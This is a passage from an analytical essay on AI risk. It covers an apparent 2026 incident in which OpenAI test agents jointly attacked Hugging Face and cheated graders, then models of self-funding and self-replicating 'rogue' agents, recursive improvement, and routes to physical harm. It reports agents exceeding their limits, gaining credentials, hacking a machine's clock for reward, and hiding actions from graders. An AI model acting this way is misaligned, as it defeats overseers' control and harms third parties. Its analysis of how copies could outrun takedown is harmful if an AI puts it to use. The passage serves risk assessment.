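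The hardest of these questions is what OpenAI's agents were trying to achieve. OpenAI says they were cheating by looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think most wanted to learn how the grading worked. They had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, with more than one label allowed. The model labeled 97 agents as interested in the grader, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts, and 66 as interested in gaining shared infrastructure or credentials. The researchers didn't have time to check these labels closely.

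The 66 are what instrumental convergence predicts, even for a goal as ordinary as passing a test. But the agents showed little interest in their own survival, which Bostrom also lists as an instrumental goal. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chances of passing or crash their run, because the results might help the other agents. One coordinator asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath", and the volunteer went ahead. This behavior doesn't fit the picture of a machine that clings to existence, but it still fits the theory if an agent treats staying in operation only as a means to its goal, because many of the volunteers had already concluded that they couldn't pass.

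The agents' help for each other is harder to explain as part of the task, because they freely shared discoveries that did nothing for their own scores. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks the habit carried over to situations where nobody had asked for cooperation. If so, the agents had acquired a tendency that OpenAI didn't intend, but that is far from having a plan of their own.

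### Could the agents have kept going?

A few months before the attack, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", which METR defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR considered what the agents could do, whether they might try it, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make it highly robust.

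According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have made a large deployment "robust", meaning they could not have hidden it from a company that was actively investigating or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. They were good at long programming jobs but much worse at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish or appear to finish. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case of an agent taking egregious action to gain long-term power.

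The events of that summer were a rough test of METR's conclusion, and they are consistent with it. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so they were not fully a rogue deployment, but nobody had authorized their joint project. The project collapsed quickly once OpenAI investigated seriously. In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models, although it found one more version still running on 29 July.

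The weak point is the condition that somebody is actively investigating. The staff who looked into the 27 June alert easily found the message board but let the run continue, so the agents did not need stealth. METR also expected rogue deployments to become much more robust within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, which would show whether the companies' defences had kept pace.

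### Bad security or bad behaviour?

People who favour the governance framing can point to a mistake behind every incident. OpenAI gave its agents tasks that nobody had solved, let them share a service, and restarted the tests two days after finding that some agents had taken control of that service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on these missed warnings, and OpenAI admits that some of them could have led to an earlier response. Anthropic took until July to find breaches that had begun in April, and it calls them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. AISI's agents were loose on the open internet four days after OpenAI's public disclosure and two days after Anthropic had stopped all its own hacking tests.

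The remedies also look ordinary. OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in its products, and found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The result is preliminary and comes from the company responsible, but it suggests that the set-up greatly affects how the system behaves.

Bad security explains how the agents got out much better than it explains why they tried. The instructions for ExploitGym made clear that only the intended flaw would count. Yet of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One dropped out because it judged the activity malicious. Three to six considered telling a human, but none did. Better security would not have changed any of this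 reasoning. It might not have contained the agents either, since the agents found previously unknown flaws after OpenAI fixed the one it knew about.

People who worry about extinction see the agents' conduct itself as a warning. OpenAI's review of its training runs found that agents cheated more and probed their surroundings more as training went on. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI also found that the longer it let an agent work, the more likely the agent was to join the message board. Companies want agents that don't give up, so they have a commercial reason to strengthen the trait that caused this behaviour. A more capable agent with the same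 habits would find more flaws and might be better at hiding what it did.

This interpretation is hard to reconcile with how narrow and clumsy the agents were. They were trying to get a passing mark, and they missed the easiest way to get one. They wrote out their plans in reasoning that OpenAI could read, and Wijk and colleagues found that they rarely tried to hide anything from people, as opposed to the automatic grader. One agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data, and another vetoed this as manipulative, although the attack on Hugging Face went ahead. A system waiting until it could seize power would behave very differently. If different instructions really can reduce the behaviour a hundredfold, it also looks more like a habit that depends on the situation than a fixed goal.

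A hundredfold reduction may still not be enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. It would have left 7 attackers instead of 700, and single agents made several of the crucial discoveries, including the credentials and the first way into the servers. I therefore think the behaviour was a real alignment problem that bad security allowed to do damage. The incidents support Carlsmith's premise that it is hard to build useful agents that never seek power in unintended ways. They give much less support to his later premise that people would fail to correct the problem, because in every case people stopped the agents once they decided to.

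### Were the agents "rogue"?

Many people immediately used the word "rogue". Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* applies it to the British case. Willison (2026) quotes the technology chief of Modal, a cloud company, on "the rogue agent". OpenAI's agents had misused software belonging to one of Modal's customers. Willison, a programmer and blogger, categorizes the same events as "accidental cyberattacks", while AISI prefers "unsanctioned".

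If a rogue agent is one that knowingly exceeds its limits, many of OpenAI's agents qualify. A July article in Fortune (2026) suggested that they might not have regarded their work as cheating, but the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues published a month later contradicts this. The word doesn't fit if it means hostile. Fortune quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's term "rogue deployment" covers agents running without people's permission, even if they aren't hostile and don't know they are exceeding their limits.

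The word "accidental" describes OpenAI's role accurately, since Hugging Face's chief executive cleared the company of malicious intent, but it fits less well for agents that had written down that the target was off limits. Like "rogue", it also leaves out the people involved, such as the staff who let the run continue on 27 June.

### Gaps in the evidence

These tests probably exaggerate how often agents in ordinary use would attack anyone, because the safeguards were off and the agents were assigned to hack. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that the protections on their public products would have caught much of the behaviour. But companies also run models internally without all of those protections, and a criminal who obtained a model might do so too. The tests are more relevant to those settings.

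Nobody can calculate a meaningful incident rate from the published numbers. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about 0.004%, while AISI's 10 out of 122 come to about 8%, nearly 2,000 times as high. Most of Anthropic's runs probably never led to a real target, whereas AISI's agents had access to the whole internet. The count of incidents may also be too low, because companies that haven't looked for breaches have none to disclose. Anthropic found its own only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

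Outside investigators depended on the companies' cooperation. OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine and could redact non-public information from their report, though they say nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where noted. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that its analysis often reflected the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. In METR's earlier assessment, any company could have withdrawn partway through without the public finding out. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims it considered neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions.

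The agreement with OpenAI also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that after incidents like this one, METR wants independent researchers to investigate both questions, which could take weeks or months. The researchers would need access to the models as well as the records. OpenAI has deactivated the research model that did most of the damage, and says even its own researchers can't use it.

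## What would let such a system sustain itself and grow beyond control?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers with OpenAI's funding, so OpenAI could stop them by withdrawing the computers and the funding. An agent without a sponsor would have to earn enough to pay for its own computing. It would also need copies on other machines in case someone shut down the one it was using. To grow beyond control, it would also have to multiply faster than people could remove it or improve faster than they could respond.

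### Earning enough to keep running

Qu and colleagues consider an agent self-funding when

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries).

R is the agent's revenue over a chosen period, such as a week, and E[R] is its expected (average) value. The costs are running the model (inference), outside tools, rented computers and storage, transaction fees, and repeating failed work.

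Two figures in their paper make the condition look easy to meet. In a LinkedIn post, a developer described an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The AI company MiniMax reports that its M2.5 model costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations. An agent with that income and that cost would spend about $168 over the 168 hours in a week and keep about $32.

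The $32 weekly profit proves very little. The revenue comes from one system and the cost from another, and both figures are claims by the systems' developers. MiniMax's dollar an hour covers only the model, so tools, servers and fees could cost no more than $4.57 a day before the system lost money. Redoing a fifth of the work would cost $33.60, more than the whole profit. One good week is also weak evidence about the next, especially if the blogging platform objects to 2,000 machine-written posts.

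Other agents cost far more to run. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents, nearly 1,000 times MiniMax's figure. Qu and colleagues complain that few tests of agents measure revenue and cost together. When costs vary this much, a success rate alone can't show whether an agent makes money.

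Even an agent that meets the condition can run out of money. If it spends $50 on each project and has a 30% chance of earning $200, it makes $10 per project on average. But if it starts with only $100, it has a 49% chance of losing everything on its first two projects. With $500, it would run out before its first payment only if its first ten projects all failed, and the chance of that is about 3%. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent needn't be profitable all the time, since a narrow trade or an occasional good spell could be enough. That is true of an agent with savings. A large gift, like the one Truth Terminal received from Andreessen, would therefore help an agent much more than a slightly better success rate.

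### What agents can earn from freelance work

The most useful evidence on revenue comes from Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which tests agents on real jobs that clients once paid freelancers to do. The organisers collected 240 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, including animations, floor plans, data analysis and sound effects. Half of the projects had taken a person more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. Human evaluators compare an agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass.

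*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) found that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Qu and colleagues relied on that figure in April 2026 when they judged that agents were still far from supporting themselves, but it is now badly out of date. The best rate had reached 15.8% by July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newest results, from 10 November, are 41.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Welingelichte Kringen, *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, 2026).

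The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with the data company Scale AI, says the best score doubles every three months. The overall rise from 2.5% to 41.3%, about four doublings, fits that rate, but most of the latest doubling came from a single model. In October, IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* still put the best models at around 20%. The score also can't exceed 100%, so it can double only once more.

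More generous testing accounts for part of the rise. In the original test, an agent could spend up to $30 on a project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, a more expensive model. The Center for AI Safety had also added a second agent, which criticised the first one's work and sent it back for changes until the work passed or the money ran out. This is a fair way to find out what a model can do, but a self-funding agent would have to pay for the critic too.

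These budgets allow a rough test of the self-funding condition. An agent paid only for accepted work breaks even when its success rate equals the cost of an attempt divided by the project's price.

| Price of the project | Break-even rate at $30 an attempt | At $50 | At $150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 (median) | 15% | 25% | 75% |
| $632.60 (mean) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

The best agent of October 2025 had a success rate below every figure in the table. A rate of 41.3% is above all but one of them. On $200 projects, an agent with that rate would average about $33 in profit per attempt if each attempt cost $50, and lose about $67 if each cost $150. The mean price is a less reliable guide because a few expensive projects raise it. Agents also still do worst at work like building plans and 3D models that have to be consistent from every side. But the Center for AI Safety found that success rates didn't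 fall as projects took people longer, so the jobs an agent can do may not all be small.

In theory, the best agents may already be able to earn enough from some freelance work to cover their costs. Doing so in practice would be harder, because the index only tests work done after the client has agreed to the job and handed over the files. It leaves out projects that need conversations with the client and those whose results take months to judge, such as search-engine marketing. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on tests of this kind wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job, because the tasks are too self-contained.

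An agent would also have to know when its work was good enough to send. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with the human evaluators about older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.25%. Judging a 3D model means opening it in the right program and looking at it from several sides, which agents do badly. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom that didn't match its own 3D model. A client who noticed would want a refund. IT Brew reports that on CheatBench, another Center for AI Safety test, the probability of cheating was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok.

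Competition is a more basic problem. Clients paid $200 when the alternative was hiring another human. If one agent can do the job for $50, so can thousands of others, and their prices will fall towards $50. Most of those agents will have owners with bank accounts, references and a way to deal with complaints. An agent with no owner has no advantage over them in honest work, though it might have one in crime because it can't go to prison.

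In broader tests of office work, agents were also useful but not yet reliable. The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the best two scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A follow-up covered six models, including Fable 5.2, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

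One informal experiment came closer to the situation of a self-funding agent. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the writer Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take him no more than 20 minutes a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were about to fund. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties, wrote the first issues, and proposed prices and a marketing plan. Meeting that target would bring in about $385 a week, more than twice MiniMax's running cost, but finding people who will pay for a newsletter is usually harder than writing one.

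### Copying faster than people can remove the copies

An agent with an income still stops when somebody switches off the machine it runs on. To outlast any single machine it needs copies, and Qu and colleagues give the condition for their survival as

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown),

where λ(spawn) is the number of working copies that each existing copy starts per day, and λ(takedown) is the rate at which people remove them. If both rates stay constant, the number of copies after t days is

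N(t) = N(0) × e^((λ(spawn) − λ(takedown)) × t).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each copy starts 0.30 new ones a day and people remove copies at a rate of 0.25 a day. The population then grows at a rate of 0.05 a day and doubles about every 14 days (ln 2 / 0.05). If people raise the removal rate to 0.35, the population halves every 14 days instead. After ten weeks, 1,000 copies would become about 33,000 in the first case and about 30 in the second. Defenders can miss some copies on a given day, but for months they have to remove copies slightly faster than the agent starts them.

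The formula describes averages, but luck matters when there are only a few copies. In the standard model, where copies start and disappear independently, the descendants of a single copy eventually die out with probability λ(takedown) / λ(spawn). With rates of 0.25 and 0.30, that is about 83%, even though the condition for growth holds. With ten copies running, the chance that all their descendants die out falls to about 16%. Removing a handful of copies in the first days could therefore achieve more than a large effort a month later.

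Real rates of copying and removal wouldn't stay constant. Each new copy costs money, so an agent's surplus limits how fast it can multiply. With the doubtful profit of $32 a week, a copy could afford to start 0.30 new ones a day only if each cost no more than about $15 to set up. As copies multiplied, they would compete for the same customers and each would earn less. Removal could get faster as people learned to recognise the copies, and since copies of one agent share weaknesses, finding one weakness might let people remove most of them. Removal could get slower if there were too many copies for hosting companies to investigate, or if some ended up in countries that ignored requests to shut them down.

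### AISI's tests of self-replication

AISI's RepliBench, published in April 2025, measures some of the abilities that copying requires. It divides the problem into obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), starting the model on new computers and keeping it running there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest version of each task, it reached that level in 9 groups. The models could rent cloud computers, but they struggled with identity checks and setting up copies that would last. AISI concluded that they didn't yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

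Allowing ten attempts makes a large difference to such results. If the attempts are independent, a model with about a 7% chance of success on each one has an even chance of succeeding at least once. An agent may get ten attempts if its failures go unnoticed and do it little harm, but probably not if it has already alarmed a hosting company.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI put the success rate of the best models on its replication tests at about 60%, up from about 5% in 2023. It still thought that a real attempt would be unlikely to succeed, because a system would have to complete many steps in a row without anyone noticing. For example, a model with a 60% chance of completing each of four stages has only a 13% chance of completing all four, unless it can repeat the stages that fail.

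These results probably understate what agents could do a year later, after new models came out in 2026. METR's more recent assessment, from early 2026, broadly agrees with them. It found that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not a robust one. The tests also measure only λ(spawn). AISI ran them in simplified environments where no hosting company or security team was trying to remove the copies, so they don't estimate λ(takedown), which matters just as much to whether copies would multiply.

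### What people could still switch off

How quickly copies of an agent can be removed depends heavily on what has been copied. An agent's own files, such as its notes and instructions, are small and easy to duplicate, but the model that reads them is larger and harder to copy. If a company supplies the model over the internet, it can cut off every copy at once. An agent that runs a freely downloadable model avoids this, but it still needs suitable chips, whose owner can turn them off.

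Payments are another place to intervene. Qu and colleagues describe three ways copies of an agent might handle money. Each copy could keep its earnings in its own wallet. All the copies could share a wallet set up by the developer, who could stop them by withdrawing the money. Or each copy could have its own wallet and pay part of any surplus to the developer as a tax. They expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because those are the profitable ones. If they are right, many early self-sovereign agents will have a human beneficiary whom investigators could look for, though an agent released as an experiment or out of conviction might have none.

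Existing attempts are fragile in other ways. Spore.fun, a 2024 project, lets agents reproduce and compete in a shared environment. Qu and colleagues point out that most such agents depend on a single source of income, usually launching new memecoins, so a change in one platform's rules can ruin them.

They also consider the objection that cloud companies and governments will prevent self-sovereign agents. They argue that central control can make such agents rarer but can't rule them out, because some provider or country will always be an exception, and that rare systems can still do great harm, as early computer viruses and botnets did. Such exceptions are a good reason to expect that a few agents might survive, but a much weaker reason to expect them to spread. A population grows only while new copies appear faster than old ones disappear, and making agents rarer requires the opposite. A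 few hundred surviving agents could be a lasting source of fraud without growing out of control.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Copying an agent doesn't make it more capable. The worry about runaway capability is that AI systems will help build better ones, which will then help even more. Suppose each gain in capability leads to another g times as large. If g is below 1, a first gain of 1 grows to a total of 1 / (1 − g), which is 2 when g is 0.5 and 10 when g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

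Whether people keep control depends on both g and how long each round of improvement takes. The formula gives the total gain but not how long it takes to arrive. Suppose g is 1.1 and each round takes six months. The total has no limit, but the gain per round takes more than three and a half years to double, which might leave time for laws and safety research to adapt. If g is 0.9 and each round takes two weeks, improvement would eventually level off, but most of the tenfold gain would arrive within a year.

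According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development.

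These are the company's estimates of its own product. Even if they are accurate, they show only that better models do more research, not how much that research improves the next model. Tasks of a few hours also leave out much of what makes research succeed, such as choosing a question worth several months of work and recognising when a promising result is an error.

In November 2026, METR estimated that a model Anthropic was using internally made the company's overall research about 1.9 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and possibly up to 3 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic decided that a slightly different model, Mythos 5.2 (Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards), had not crossed one of the company's own thresholds for dangerous autonomy. Mowshowitz thinks METR's estimate rules out confidence in that decision, because the two models are fairly close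 in ability. He also thinks such decisions rest largely on impressions, even though the company collects a lot of data for them.

With a constant factor of 1.9, research would go nearly twice as fast but would not keep accelerating. For growth to feed itself, the faster research would have to produce models that keep raising the factor. A single estimate can't show whether that is happening, but a series over several years might, if METR measured each one in the same way.

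### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks a runaway process of this kind is unlikely. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he criticises the idea that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is far more intelligent than any human. He considers this an extraordinary claim that would need very strong evidence, and gives several reasons to expect growth to slow instead.

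Good ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling for decades, but economists estimate that by the 2010s each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. AI research could follow the same pattern. Someone who expects a runaway process can reply that the doublings did continue, because the number of researchers grew fast enough, and that AI could supply extra researchers much faster than universities can. The history of computer chips can't settle whether the supply of AI researchers would grow faster than the difficulty of the problems.

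Thorstad also argues that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts become bottlenecks. If AI did 80% of a laboratory's work ten times as fast and people did the rest at their old speed, the laboratory would be only about 3.6 times as fast overall. Even if AI did its share instantly, the laboratory would be only five times as fast. OpenAI's uneven success rates suggest that such bottlenecks exist now. They may not last, since companies have good reason to work on them. The time it takes to build chip factories and power stations will be harder to shorten, and Thorstad adds that physical limits must eventually end any period of rapid growth.

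His most interesting objection is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources put into it. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly steady improvement. This is important evidence, but it depends on the scale used to measure improvement. Chess ratings are designed so that a player with a 200-point advantage should score about 76% against an opponent, whatever their level. A program that gained 200 points every few years would improve at a steady rate by this measure, but each version would still beat the last one comfortably. Control depends on how much power a given improvement brings, which neither ratings nor computing budgets measure.

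If Thorstad is right about diminishing returns, g will fall as ideas get harder to find. If g starts at 1.2, above the threshold, and falls by 10% each round, the gains grow for two rounds and then shrink. The formula then gives a total of about 8.2 times the original gain, less than a constant g of 0.9 would produce. Someone who measured g only in the first round would wrongly predict unlimited growth.

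Thorstad's objections therefore count strongly against growth that never stops, but they are less reassuring about a large gain that eventually stops. An eightfold improvement in a system that already finds security flaws as well as the best humans might defeat existing controls, particularly if it happened within a few months. He has good reason to place the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion, but a government may still want to prepare for a large burst of progress that nobody has shown to be likely.

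### Which conditions depend on each other

An agent could meet the condition for money without meeting the other two. If it ran a profitable newsletter from one rented server, it would fund itself, but the hosting company could shut it down in a minute. Copies could multiply without honest earnings if they ran on hijacked computers, as computer worms do, although this would give victims and the police a reason to look for them. Agents could become more capable inside a company's laboratory without earning money or leaving its computers, because the company's investors would cover the costs.

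The conditions are much more closely connected for an agent that nobody sponsors. It has to be capable enough to earn money, which it needs to pay for copies and might also use to become more capable. FrontierML, a test described by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 481*, gives an agent $10, $50 or $200 to spend on computing and data for each of 21 machine-learning tasks, such as training a model to generate screenshots. The stronger agents produced better models when they had more to spend. In 28% of attempts, they trained a new model from scratch or added newly trained parts to an existing one.

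Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, overstates this result in presenting it as evidence that AI can now spend money to improve itself. The agents built models specialised for particular tasks, not a better version of the large model that was running them. An agent might use a specialised model to do a paid job more cheaply, so the test does support a link from money to further earnings. But training a leading general model costs far more than freelance work is likely to bring in, and an agent on its own would more plausibly improve by switching to a new model released by a company.

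Rapid growth in capability is therefore most likely to begin inside a well-funded laboratory, while uncontrolled copying would begin outside one. Each could make the other worse, because a laboratory's progress would give agents elsewhere better models to run on, and a very capable system that escaped from a laboratory would find it easier to earn money and start copies. Outsiders could notice uncontrolled copying more easily, since a self-sovereign agent has to deal with customers, hosting companies and payment services, any of which might become suspicious. Research inside a laboratory requires no such contact, so people outside would learn that g was rising only if the company measured it and told them.

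## How could a system without a body cause physical harm, and how much?

An agent could earn money, copy itself and become more capable without physically hurting anybody. The blog post *Memetic Judo #2* describes a common argument that people are safe from a badly aligned AI as long as nobody puts it in a robot. According to this argument, software confined to the internet can do little to the physical world, and it would have no reason to turn against people while it needed them to maintain its servers and power supply.

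The post credits Karl von Wendt with the reply that a human dictator couldn't invade a country on his own either. Dictators rely on soldiers and officials. The comparison shows that power doesn't require physical strength, but a dictator takes over institutions that people already obey, and software would still need a way to get people to obey it.

In a stronger version of the objection, Mueller argues that however well a machine calculates, people supply its electricity, hardware and maintenance and can stop supplying them. This is true of every AI system today. But unplugging a system works only if somebody notices the harm in time, knows which machines to switch off and can do without them. A hospital that runs its pharmacy on an AI system can't switch it off as casually as someone closing a chatbot. Although dependence on people limits how long a system can act against their wishes, it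 can still do harm before they react, and its dependence doesn't limit how much.

Software can reach the physical world through networked equipment, people it pays, people it persuades or deceives, and authority that institutions delegate to it.

### Networked equipment

Computers run pumps, valves and circuit breakers in factories, waterworks and power grids. To do damage through them, an AI system would have to get into the facility's office network, cross from there to the industrial controls, and understand the equipment well enough to do more than shut it down. Security staff may spot the intrusion, operators may notice odd readings and take over by hand, and many plants have mechanical safety devices that aren't connected to any network. In December 2015, human hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored power within hours by going to the substations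 and operating the switches themselves.

AISI tests how well AI models can attack simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two of them. "The Last Ones" is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" is an industrial control system that takes seven steps.

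AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck on the ordinary computers in the range, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial controls. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show how much of the rise from 3 to 6 was luck.

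Both ranges were easy targets in that the model started with access to a network nobody was defending, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI therefore built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to beat it.

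In results published on 1 December, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's median run at 15.4 hours and $168. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but that would still be very high for an attack this cheap.

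Some flaws made the test easier. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, though no log-in details. The range had automatic protection software but no security team, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' own defences for technical reasons. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also warns that the results don't reflect public versions of the models, which have safeguards against hacking. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity authority, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

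None of this shows that a model can cause physical damage. In Zero Energy, the models' goal was to control a company's research computers, so the most impressive result concerns the stage of an attack furthest from physical equipment. Cooling Tower is closer, but its seven-step simulation leaves out much of what operators and mechanical safety devices would do. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 39% of hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

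Most of the harm from real attacks so far has come from lost services rather than damaged machines. Engadget reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, lost some online services for days after an AI-powered hack. Missed payments can hurt people who have no savings.

### People who are paid

RentaHuman, a website that opened in early 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical errands. People list their services and rates, and an agent can search the listings and book someone for tasks such as collecting a parcel or photographing a place. An agent therefore no longer needs a body to get an errand done, but the site's existence isn't evidence that agents use it without an owner's backing or that anyone has used it to cause harm.

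An agent hiring people would need money, clear instructions and some way to check the work. Checking is difficult for software because it can't inspect the work in person, so it would have to rely on a photograph or pay somebody else to look. Workers can also ask questions, refuse or call the police. Someone who delivers a parcel may have no idea what it is for, but a chemist or an electrician usually understands the job well enough to recognise a dangerous request. Suppliers of hazardous materials often ask who is buying them and why.

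A system might avoid the suspicion of skilled workers if it could teach their skills to unskilled people. The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus not known to cause disease. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best AI models of the time, with the models' safety filters off.

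The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but that difference was not quite statistically significant. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

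People in both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model, perhaps because watching somebody handle a delicate instrument teaches more than reading about it. Participants with AI did get further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 monitored steps, a larger share of the AI group reached the step, so the models seem to have helped people get started more than finish.

The trial can't rule out a large effect on the core sequence. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete it, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder. But its participants had no expert help and only four hours of training in using AI, and the models they used are now more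 than a year old. The result is reassuring about beginners using mid-2025 models, but it is little evidence about current models or people who already have laboratory experience.

### People who are persuaded or deceived

Persuasion costs less than paying people and can reach those whose jobs give them access to something important. The system must be able to contact them and give them a reason to believe it. The obstacles are their own judgement, their colleagues, identity checks and rules that require two people to approve a dangerous action.

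*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with human persuaders. The team, which included researchers from AISI and Oxford, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions), who had chosen the topics and researched them in advance. The debaters moved participants' ratings 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

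Debaters who had lost to an AI spent two four-hour sessions studying it, and it still beat them. Its advantage disappeared only when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, while debaters wrote 54 and took more than a minute and a half. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were poor at noticing which persuaders gave them false information.

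In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. This supports the claim that AI can influence what people do as well as what they say. But the experiment can't show whether AI could persuade anyone to disable a safety system, which is very different from giving a few pence to a respected charity.

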